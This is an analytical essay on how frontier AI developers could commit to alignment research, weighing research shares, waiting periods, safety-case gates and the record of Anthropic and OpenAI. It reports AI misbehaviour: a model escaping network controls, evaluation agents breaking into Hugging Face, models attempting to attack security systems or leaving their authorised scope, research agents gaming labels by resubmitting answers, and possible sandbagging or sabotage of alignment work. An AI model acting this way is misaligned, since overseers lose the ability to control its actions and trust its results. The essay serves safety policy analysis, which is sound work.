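Obligations can also aim to keep automated research under control. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) set out four safeguards after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and government. Two of the safeguards apply by the time AI agents do most of a developer's research and engineering. The paper defines this as the point at which giving up the agents would reduce the developer's productivity more than laying off half its researchers and engineers. A developer would reach this point well before AI could replace its entire staff.

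By the time the trigger is met, the developer should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its models, even if agents do most of that work. It should also be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs, and it should have a plan for restricting them or shutting them down.

The other two safeguards apply by the time AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities rapidly, perhaps within a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power of a frontier training run. The developer should quickly tell its home government about any catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models it uses only internally. Its security should stop well-funded attackers, its own employees and the AI systems themselves from stealing critical software.

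None of this requires alignment research, but the first safeguard limits how a developer can automate it. Clymer and colleagues say that developers should not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. If agents doing the work of 200 researchers produce more results than the human staff can understand, the developer can't use all of them to show that its next model is safe. It would have to hire more reviewers, slow the agents down or find better ways to check their work.

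The safeguards also give developers a reason to study alignment. Oversight and monitoring must withstand agents that try to undermine them, unless the developer has strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy. These controls are expensive and slow research, so evidence of alignment would be valuable to a company that wanted to relax them.

As a commitment, though, the proposal is incomplete. Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", and nobody is obliged to act on them. They also warned in April 2025 that most of the safety practices would take more than two years to prepare. Nineteen months later, Anthropic declared that its own threshold for automated research had been met, so a company that started preparing at the time of the warning might still have been unprepared.

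### A wait before new models help build the next ones

Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, a new frontier model can work on safety before it works on capabilities. This reserves the best AI labour for safety, instead of a percentage of all AI labour. Amodei wants US law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model to train its successors, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a wait of perhaps nine months.

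If a developer finished a frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait would keep its newest model out of capabilities research about 12% of the time, and a 90-day wait about 75%. Under a nine-month wait, capabilities researchers would always be at least two generations behind. But they could still use as many copies of the older models as they liked, so a waiting period would not stop alignment's share of total labour from shrinking.

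These proposals also raise the question of whether to exempt alignment research. The AI Futures Project favors a long wait partly because it delays the point at which AI systems could sabotage research and align the next model to themselves. That sabotage would do the most damage in alignment research. Under an exemption like Anthropic's, a model could start this work in its first two weeks, when the company knows least about the model. Without an exemption, alignment researchers would have to use older models to study new dangers.

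A developer could divide the work by how well people can check it. During the wait, the new model might work on problems whose results outsiders can test on fresh data, while the developer studies the model. The model would not help train or assess its successor until the wait was over.

### A safety case before the next training run

A developer that owes a share of effort or a waiting period meets its obligation once it has put in the effort or let the time pass. If it owes a safety case, it cannot continue until it has made a good enough argument that continuing is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied this approach, long used in aviation and nuclear power, to decisions about both developing and deploying AI systems.

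With a gate, missing safety evidence would hold up the next model, which addresses the worry that companies will fund alignment only when misalignment gets in the way of progress. Nobody has to guess the right percentage in advance, because the company will move more people to the problem if 5% isn't enough.

OpenAI has moved towards this kind of rule. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The documentation would cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI hopes the documentation will eventually amount to full safety cases, but calls these an "aspirational north star" because each new level of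 capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI accepts that this slows its releases. During training, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet be confident that the models are aligned. Alignment matters more as a model gains wider access.

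A safety case for a research model has to break "the model is aligned" into claims that somebody can test. Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* how OpenAI has engaged Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, to examine four such claims. The claims are that training did not reward the model for subverting its developer, that the model does not attempt subversion in hard tests, that it has not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. If the monitors miss an attempt, the record of internal use may not show it.

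Perhaps no developer could make a convincing case for resuming. Commenting on a November proposal from OpenAI, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that researchers know of no way to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is, and probably won't find one soon. His comment appears under Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). If he is right, a developer that applied its commitment honestly would stay paused for a long time, under growing pressure to accept a weaker argument. It could reduce the risk of giving in by writing down the required claims and evidence in advance, but it would still have to be willing to stop for an unknown period.

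A pause on only the largest training runs also leaves other research free to continue, including experiments on better algorithms. Stein-Perlman points out that a company would keep accumulating better algorithms, which it could use all at once when the pause ended. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much computing power went into developing each of 36 innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. His analysis suggests that limits on computing power would probably not slow such work dramatically on their own. But among the innovations that used significant resources, the amount needed doubled each year, so limits on experiments might have more effect in future than they would have had in the past.

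Delay also carries safety risks. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to defend against other AI. A company that stopped might lack the tools to protect infrastructure from the systems of companies that had not. But The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* quotes his view that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. A hold could exempt defensive work, as long as that work used models that had already passed a safety case.

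Others want the gate written into law, or want a ban instead. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei's legislative proposals include safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance their models further. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. With a gate, a developer could in principle use a safety case to get such a system approved, but a ban rules this out. Amodei thinks stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable.

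### A limit that lifts when research succeeds

Under Pachocki's proposal of 22 November 2026, the subject of Stein-Perlman's comment, developers would agree on a limit to how capable their models could become. They would not cross it until their alignment research had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects these monitors to become less reliable as models improve.

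This if-then commitment would require the developer to do a piece of alignment research. It would apply to every company that signed it, so a developer would not fall behind simply by being careful. It would also direct research towards a known weakness, whereas a general safety case might let a developer compensate for weak monitoring with other evidence.

But the proposal is still an outline. Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply, according to do Rosario's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (2026). *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that he also did not specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed more broadly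 that developers should prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross an agreed limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they want the criteria for the first limit to focus on how well people can monitor the models, but leave open how anyone would enforce the limit.

Pachocki would define the limit partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, or piece of text. A lower score means better predictions. Davidmanheim points out that companies cut text into tokens differently. If one company treats a word as one token and another splits it into two, the second company's model has less to predict at each step, so its perplexity will be lower even if it is no better. He says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put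 Anthropic closer to the limit than it should be. Companies could correct for this, but Stein-Perlman raises two problems that are harder to fix. A developer could make its model slightly worse at predicting text without losing any capability it cared about. It could also keep improving a model through later training, which a perplexity limit would not restrict.

### A specimen commitment

The following commitment is an illustration. No developer has adopted it, and the numbers are there to show how the parts fit together.

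1. This commitment takes effect when the developer meets either the acceleration test or the substitution test, as version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy defines them.
2. Within 60 days, the developer will raise alignment research from 5% to 20% of its total research labour, human and AI, and from 5% to 20% of the computing power it uses for research. It will use the definition of alignment research that it published before the trigger.
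3. Every quarter, the developer will publish both percentages, the projects it counted and what they found, including failures.
4. If a reviewer named in advance has not accepted a safety case within six months of the trigger, the developer will neither start nor continue any training run larger than the largest it had completed by the trigger date. The hold will last until the reviewer accepts a safety case.

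If these terms had bound Anthropic when it declared its threshold met on 10 November 2026, it would have had until 9 January 2027 to reach the 20% share and until 10 May to get a safety case accepted. Even if the developer in the earlier example waited until the last day to raise the share, alignment would get about 900 researcher-months before the safety case deadline, compared with 300 if the share stayed at 5%.

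The share and the hold make up for each other's weaknesses. A developer could reach 20% by relabelling product work, but that would not help it produce an acceptable safety case. With a hold alone, a developer might just wait, or rush to gather evidence late, whereas the share requires research to begin well before the deadline. The quarterly reports would give outsiders an early sign if the safety case was in trouble.

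The fourth clause would be the hardest to accept. After one of its models got past network controls during training on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks. A hold under the specimen has no maximum length, and a company might reasonably refuse to sign unless its rivals signed too.

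The hold would also leave up to 80% of the developer's research labour free to improve algorithms in smaller experiments. A stricter version could cap the computing power for those experiments until the reviewer accepted a safety case.

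## Why is a research result harder to promise than a safeguard?

A developer that promises a filter against weapons advice knows roughly what it has to build. If it promises to show that its next model is trustworthy, it may not know how to do that, how long it will take or what would count as success. It may also have to rely on AI systems it doesn't yet trust. The specimen commitment, with its 20% share of research labour and its hold on larger training runs, addresses some of these problems better than others.

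### Nobody can promise a discovery

Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed a threshold once it had put the required safeguards in place and reassessed the model. Such a rule works if somebody knows how to build the safeguards.

Karnofsky, who had moved to Anthropic and led the work on version 3.0 of its policy, describes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* what the company did to make its models resist jailbreaks. Engineers built classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, into the production systems and kept them cheap enough to run. Other staff handled false alarms, decided which customers could be exempt and made sure that partners selling access to the models ran the same checks. The work involved many teams with other priorities, but most of it consisted of tasks the company could identify and assign.

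By contrast, Karnofsky found the goals for the next tier of safeguards "daunting and abstract". Anthropic could try long shots that would probably waste effort, or make small improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. He concludes that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable, just as a runner may go faster chasing a personal best than a world record. Much of Anthropic's work on misaligned AI is exploratory, and he thinks it is very hard to say whether it will succeed. AI might speed up the research enough for developers to understand the risks well, but they might also end up with only an educated guess.

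The tier that Karnofsky found daunting was largely about security, so some safeguards also depend on unsolved research. In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), said that a developer whose AI can automate AI research might need security against states, or arguments about control and alignment, that "might not be technically possible even today". Anthropic cites a similar judgement by RAND, which considers its highest security level "currently not possible" and thinks that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

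The difference between safeguards and research is therefore one of degree. RAND can at least describe the measures its highest level would involve. Researchers can also reasonably aim for some results by a set date, if they have a promising method and a way to measure success. Anthropic called its goal of matching its bug bounty participants at finding jailbreaks "a research problem". But by October 2026, nearly three months before the deadline, its automated system had matched or beaten the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. Anthropic judged the result itself, but it had said beforehand what it would compare. Nobody has an equally good way to measure whether a model will stay honest when people can no longer check its work.

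The best fix is to promise effort and make further scaling depend on the result, as the sample commitment does. The developer controls how much research it does and whether it scales further, so it can keep both promises even if the research fails.

Anthropic's policy contains parts of this repair. GovAI suggests that the company could also commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, which would be a promise of effort. Version 3.4 already includes a conditional promise to wait. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But it can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*,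 points out that the policy's table of commitments omits what he considers the most likely case, where a strong competitor has weaker safety measures and Anthropic has no significant lead.

A promise to wait can also distort judgements about whether the trigger has been met. Under the earlier policy, Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the capabilities that would have required a pause, although he doesn't think the company judged unreasonably. The specimen would create the same pressure, because declaring the trigger met would start a six-month countdown to a hold that might last for years.

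A narrower condition would reduce this pressure. The safety case might cover only the next step, such as a training run up to twice as large as the largest completed one, and the developer would need a new case for the step after that. That is easier than showing that every later model will be safe. But a reviewer might approve each small step mainly because the last one did no visible harm, so each case should require new evidence about the larger model.

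### The research may take longer than the trigger allows

A developer can install a known safeguard before needing it. Research takes time, and a trigger based on automated AI research may start the alignment work just as AI progress speeds up.

Suppose that capability, measured for example by time horizon, doubles every four months. Once a model reaches the trigger, the developer takes one month to detect this, three to move people and computing power to alignment, and eight to do the research. If the developer keeps scaling during those 12 months, capability doubles three times and reaches eight times its level at the trigger. The trigger must therefore be set at one-eighth of the dangerous level. If a time horizon of 160 hours were dangerous, the developer would have to act at 20 hours.

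More generally, if the whole response takes T months and capability doubles every D months, the dangerous level must be at least 2^(T/D) times the trigger level. Automation can shorten T by speeding up alignment research, but it can also shorten D. In the table, detection and build-up always take four months in total, and the other two numbers vary.

| Capability doubles every | Research takes | Whole response takes | Doublings | Dangerous level must exceed trigger by a factor of |
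|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 12 months | 3 | 8 |
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 2 | 4 |
| 2 months | 4 months | 8 months | 4 | 16 |
| 2 months | 2 months | 6 months | 3 | 8 |
| 2 months | No time | 4 months | 2 | 4 |

Halving the research time cuts the factor from 8 to 4. But if automation also makes capability double every two months, the factor rises to 16. The developer needs more warning than before, even though its alignment research goes twice as fast. Getting back to a factor of 8 would require research four times as fast as the original. Even if AI did the research instantly, the developer would need a factor of 4, because noticing the trigger and reorganising would still take four months. Preparations such as reserving computing power and training staff therefore become more valuable as progress speeds up.

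One month is an optimistic estimate of how long detection takes. According to Karnofsky, more than nine months after Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections as a precaution, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was high. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled came about a year after the faster growth began.

Evaluation schedules can add to the delay. In October 2024, Anthropic extended one of its deadlines for a full assessment from three months of accumulated improvements to six, because three months had left teams too little time to improve their tests. If detection took six months in the first example, the factor would rise from 8 to about 19.

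A trigger may also be announced with little warning. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports, citing CASRAI, a research administration organisation, that Anthropic had earlier said only, in its stock market filing, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. A developer that had waited for that warning, or for the declaration itself, before starting eight months of research would probably have started too late.

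Anthropic's policy once required a sixfold buffer between its current models and a dangerous capability. The company dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. The same objection applies to the table, since nobody knows exactly where the dangerous level is or how fast capability will grow next year. That uncertainty doesn't justify having no buffer, though, and a developer can update its estimate as the pace changes.

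Many people would think the danger remote at one-sixteenth of the dangerous level. A developer can use the hold to stop capability from growing if the research runs late, instead of setting the trigger for every duty that low.

The specimen's hold begins six months after the trigger. With one month for detection, capability grows for seven months before the hold, by a factor of about 3.4 if it doubles every four months but more than 11 if it doubles every two. The deadline should therefore depend on growth as well as time. The hold could begin after six months or one further doubling, whichever comes first. Capability would then grow by a factor of about 2.4 or 2.8 before the hold, so the protection would be nearly the same at either speed. However, the hold would last longer. If the build-up took three months and the research four, a developer whose models doubled in capability every two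 months would wait five months instead of one.

Even these figures apply only if the hold stops all growth. Only the stricter version of the specimen, which caps computing power for smaller experiments, would come close to doing that.

What a developer pauses also matters. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused general releases of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. That limits public access, but a model can speed up AI research inside the company without being released. Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run addresses this more directly, but at one doubling every four months, a six-week delay gains only about a third of a doubling.

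### Success is hard to define in advance

Researchers often find out partway through a project that they specified the wrong result, so a developer that promises an exact result to avoid later arguments may end up owing the wrong one. In 2026, Anthropic promised a prototype of "provable inference", a way to prove which model weights had produced an output. It built one but concluded that the term suggested too narrow an approach, because several other methods could provide the same assurance. A contract for one particular kind of proof might have stopped the company from using a better method.

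Alignment goals are harder to specify. Anthropic had also planned to review samples of its training data for serious conflicts with Claude's constitution. The review found nothing that existing checks had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. In October 2026, it retired the broader alignment goal while it considered which goals would be most effective. A rigid commitment would have forced its staff to continue a review they considered redundant. But Anthropic had designed the review to catch conflicts that Claude could detect, so finding nothing new is weak evidence about anything Claude could not detect.

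A fixed target can also distort the work. Karnofsky warns that people who must carry out a requirement they think is unreasonable may try to satisfy its wording instead of its purpose. Even a reasonable target can draw effort away from other work. To protect its model weights, Anthropic put much of its effort into limiting how quickly data could leave its network. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected less glamorous protections against a wider range of threats. Research agents may exploit a target more thoroughly than people do, as when they worked out correct labels by resubmitting their answers.

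Anthropic has replaced detailed requirements with broader ones. In October 2024, it stopped prescribing individual ASL-3 safeguards and instead stated what the safeguards had to achieve. In version 3.0, it replaced its lists of controls for future capability levels with a description of the argument a developer should be able to make. Anthropic calls such lists "overly rigid" and says it can't specify in advance which tests or protections will be needed. This reasoning is especially strong for alignment research, because a list written today can't include methods that nobody has invented yet, but a future safety argument could rely on them.

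Critics reply that the company then judges its own argument. Mowshowitz says that a company determined enough to proceed can always produce a safety case that convinces itself. Listed controls were valuable to outsiders because Anthropic would have to adopt them, even if they proved expensive, or admit that it had not. With an argument, it is much less clear when a company has failed. He adds that people who trust Anthropic to judge its own case may not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to do the same. GovAI likewise says that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework" for now. Anthropic accepts part of the criticism, acknowledging that developers may disagree about what makes a good risk assessment and that third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

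The change also coincided with a weaker duty to stop. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic says people expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more but did not expect it to remove the if-then commitments. Karnofsky replies that people should expect a completely new kind of framework to change dramatically. Requiring an argument does not by itself weaken a commitment, because a developer could still have to stop if an independent reviewer rejected the argument. But the critics are right about version 3.0, where Anthropic usually judges its own argument and can often continue even if the argument is weak.

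The sample commitment names a reviewer in advance so that the developer doesn't judge its own work, but it doesn't specify what a good safety case must show. The fix is to agree beforehand on which questions the case must answer and which results would make it fail, while leaving the methods open. One question might be whether the developer's audits would detect a model trained to hide its goals.

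One of the failure conditions could come from a test in which outsiders train some models to be misaligned, mix them with ordinary models and ask the developer's auditors to find them. To pass, the auditors would have to catch a stated share of the misaligned models without wrongly flagging too many ordinary ones. Anthropic already tests its audits on deliberately misaligned models. Failing the outsiders' test would be enough to reject the safety case, but the reviewer would still have to accept the whole argument before approving it. The developer would therefore gain little from optimising for this one test.

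The test would need to include enough models to be informative. Suppose the auditors must find nine misaligned models out of ten. A method that catches only 80% of such models on average would still have about a 38% chance of passing. If the auditors must instead find 45 out of 50, which is the same share, that chance falls to about 5%. The reviewer should also approve any change to the test before the developer sees the results. Otherwise the developer could fail a requirement and then change it on the grounds that it was too rigid.

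### AI produces the evidence about AI

In automated alignment research, models closely related to the one under test may help design the test and write up the result, so a misaligned model could influence the evidence about its successor. When a red team tests a filter, the filter doesn't help with either task.

For this situation, Anthropic recommends "very high evidentiary standards" to the whole industry. It doesn't say how high they should be, but it recommends supporting the case with restricted access, code review, monitoring and evidence that the models do not tend to deceive or manipulate people.

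At this stage, a developer can no longer rely on the simplest safety argument, that the model is incapable of doing the dangerous thing. In early 2025, Painter described safety cases as mostly arguments of this kind. He expected that developers would have to assume their models were capable and show that their monitors and other controls worked, and he worried that this change would not come fast enough. Automated alignment research makes the change unavoidable, because a developer can hardly argue that a model good enough to carry out difficult safety research is too weak to distort the results.

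The danger also includes many small failures of effort. Anthropic calls this "diffuse sandbagging" in its August 2026 Risk Report and separately claims that catastrophic harm from it is likely to be mitigated. It gives this claim about a page at most, compared with roughly six for other reversible threats from internal use. Anthropic also warns that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, in which case evidence about today's models could be a poor guide to the next ones.

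Safeguard testing faces a milder version of the problem, because AI now helps to test safeguards too. When Anthropic's automated red team finds a jailbreak, a person can check it by trying the same prompt, whether or not the system that found it is trustworthy. But if an AI system reports that it searched for deception and found none, repeating one of its tests doesn't show that the search was thorough. It is therefore much safer for developers to use an untrusted system to find problems than to rely on it to rule them out.

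The specimen does not specify who produces the evidence. It should require the developer to list every result its safety case depends on and give the reviewer the raw data and code behind each one. People, or an AI system the reviewer has already accepted for this purpose, should then reproduce those results.

Checking a random sample would be easier but would offer much less protection. Suppose AI agents produce 1,000 results and reviewers check 150 of them at random. If 20 results are false, the reviewers have about a 96% chance of checking at least one false result. If only one result is false but the whole case depends on it, they have a 15% chance of checking it. If the developer instead identifies 40 results as essential, reviewers can check all of them and still make far fewer than 150 checks. A developer whose case depends on more results than anyone can check would have to find a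 simpler argument or keep waiting.

Reproducing a result doesn't fix a badly designed experiment, such as a test the model can recognise. Reviewers should therefore design some experiments of their own and keep them hidden from the models being tested.

All this checking takes time. If it added two months to the 12-month response in the first example, the dangerous level would have to be about 11 times the trigger level, up from 8. The developer should include that time when it sets the trigger, because the pressure to shorten the checks will be greatest when the research is already late.

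## Have developers kept such promises when the condition arrived?

The record is short, but so far developers have kept their promises about safeguards better than their promises about alignment. Anthropic's protections against weapons advice were working when it released the first model that might have needed them, and OpenAI slowed work on a model that reached its Critical threshold for hacking. But OpenAI reportedly never gave its alignment team the computing power it had pledged. Anthropic retired the only alignment goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap three weeks before it declared that its threshold for automated research had been met.

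### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to give its superalignment team 20% of its secured computing power over four years. The work was to begin at once, so the pledge had no trigger condition to dispute.

In May 2024, Fortune reported that the team had never come close to getting that much. About half a dozen people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more processors. Jan Leike, who had just resigned as the team's co-leader, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, ten months after announcing it.

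According to Fortune's sources, OpenAI had never made clear how it would calculate the 20%, or whether the team would get it evenly over the four years or mostly at the end. If the pledge was worth 100 units of computing, an even schedule would have given the team about 21 in its ten months, while a schedule weighted towards the fourth year might have given it one or two. OpenAI could have described either as on track. The reports come from insiders, not from an audit, so the size of the shortfall is unknown.

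OpenAI's promise should have been easy to keep, because the company only had to hand over computing power it had already secured. It reportedly preferred to use that computing power for other things. A commitment triggered by automated research would require the same decision when computing power was worth even more to the company, so it would need a schedule and published accounts from the first month.

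### Anthropic's weapons safeguards

Anthropic's best example of a kept promise is its ASL-3 protections, which it had promised for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025 it activated them for Claude Opus 4, although it did not know whether the model had crossed that threshold.

Anthropic says that the policy required safeguards before a model could launch, which showed people in a large and growing organisation how much the safeguards mattered. The company also found that it could meet the standard alone and at reasonable cost.

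That is the company's own judgement, and nobody knows what it would have built without the policy. Some other developers have added similar filters, either because they followed Anthropic's example or because any careful company would have wanted them. Anthropic also made the promise easier to keep eight days before the activation, when version 2.2 of its policy took effect and excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop.

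Even so, Anthropic built real protections and had them ready in time, partly because it had described ASL-3 in detail well in advance. It had left the later levels largely undefined, so its staff had no comparable list for them.

Doubt about the threshold was also a reason for caution, because Anthropic already had the filters and could easily switch them on early. If it had instead promised to stop training until researchers solved a problem, the same doubt would have been a strong reason to wait for better evidence.

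If its models reached a threshold, Anthropic planned to change its own behaviour and use the evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act too. But it couldn't say that its models were definitely dangerous, so its case was weak. US policy had meanwhile shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.

### The pause pledge

Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if it could not build the safeguards. Anthropic had expected others to make the same promise, but they did not. It removed the commitment language in version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026.

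Anthropic openly withdrew the promise before the condition arrived. It had not declared that any model had crossed a threshold for which it lacked safeguards, so the withdrawal did not break the promise. For anyone who had counted on Anthropic to keep the promise once a model crossed such a threshold, the effect was much the same as if Anthropic had broken it.

Karnofsky acknowledged that the move away from an implied promise to pause was the biggest change in version 3.0. The company's main reason was that if it paused alone, it would help less careful rivals. Regulation could have bound those rivals too, but according to GovAI, Karnofsky did not think sufficient regulation was likely.

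The pledge had always allowed exceptions. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor coming close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy added a much broader exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections.

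Critics reply that even an imperfect pledge was useful. If Anthropic had released a dangerous model despite a public promise not to, it would have faced intense scrutiny and possibly regulation. A pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious, which might have pushed others to act. GovAI doubts that there would be the same reaction if Anthropic admitted to unacceptable risk in a Risk Report. Some people also lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the pledge was binding, despite the escape clause in the footnote.

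GovAI reviewers Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund were at first rather negative about the change, then became more positive. They saw three choices for Anthropic. It could keep the pledge and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the pledge and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why, which they preferred. They also gave weight to Anthropic not having lowered any existing protection. Anthropic had also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they were more effective and cost about the same.

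Williams and Freund were less worried than other critics, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If well-informed observers already doubted the pledge, it was providing less assurance than its wording suggested. But pausing, their first option, might have set a company back less than they assumed, at least if the pause was short. Later in 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks, and neither obviously lost its place at the frontier. A pause until a research problem is solved could last years, and no company has tried one.

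The pledge might soon have applied to automated research. Under version 2.2, AI that could compress two years of progress into one would have met the upper research threshold, and Anthropic would have needed security strong enough to stop states. Anthropic declared a similar threshold met less than nine months after it dropped the pledge, but its largest security project was not due until July 2027. If the old policy had still been in force, Anthropic might have had to stop, rely on interim measures or invoke the escape clause. It might also have read its evidence differently, because declaring the threshold met would have obliged it to do much more.

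Some critics think that people who worked on if-then commitments should instead have pressed governments for direct measures, such as legal liability for harm or a moratorium on new data centres. Neither approach has slowed AI much. The practice of testing for dangerous capabilities and publishing a plan for them has at least influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union, but it has not yet led any government to require a pause when a model reaches a stated capability.

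### OpenAI at its Critical threshold

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires it to halt further development when a model reaches Critical capability in either cybersecurity or self-improvement, until it has specified adequate safeguards. How OpenAI applied the cyber rule in 2026 is therefore the best available guide to what it might do about automated research.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed on 7 August that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI paused work on the model that fell short of new security controls and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

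Whether OpenAI followed its rule depends on the word "specified". It listed stricter controls in the same announcement, so it could argue that it had specified a standard almost immediately and had no reason to halt work that met it. It could also say that it had not yet formally found the model to be Critical. Both arguments are defensible, but they show how short a mandatory halt can be when the developer writes the standard that ends it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had concluded in 2025 that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not state a level of assurance.

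OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting it.

OpenAI was already slowing its training because, in July, agents running one of its hacking evaluations had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the finding about Astra as reasons for slowing down, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the two-week training pause to the break-in. The table separates the causes as far as OpenAI's statements allow.

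| What OpenAI did in 2026 | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet | Hugging Face break-in |
| Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks | Hugging Face break-in |
| From 7 August, paused Astra work that fell below the new security controls | Critical threshold |
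| Held its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August | Both |
| On 1 September, designated Astra as Critical and announced limits on access to its hacking capabilities | Critical threshold |
| From 20 September, stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days | A model's escape from network controls |
| Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Failure to meet OpenAI's safety standards |

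Incidents therefore caused most of the outright stoppages, while the policy mainly raised security standards and delayed parts of one model's development. The policy may have mattered more than the table shows, because OpenAI's staff already had a definition of Critical and a body responsible for applying it when the test results came in.

The company then released Astra with restrictions, having judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the previous model. Other filters had to catch the rest, about one request in 12. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced hacking capabilities. OpenAI sees sales of its models for cyberdefence as a critical source of revenue, so it had a strong reason to find a way to release Astra.

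The summer's events led to alignment work as well as security work. OpenAI applied its alignment techniques to more stages of training and moved safety and alignment work to its new secure environments first. A commitment on alignment research should give this work the same priority, because a pause on all use of a new model also stops the people trying to align it.

OpenAI ran tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. The previous model, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. But before the end of September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The newer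 model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back models like this one when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

OpenAI deserves credit for giving up a planned release over an alignment failure. But it had not promised in advance what result would block the release, so it could have released the model without breaking any clear commitment. The two models also show why a developer has to meet an alignment duty again with each new model, since Astra's good behaviour did not guarantee that its successor would behave as well.

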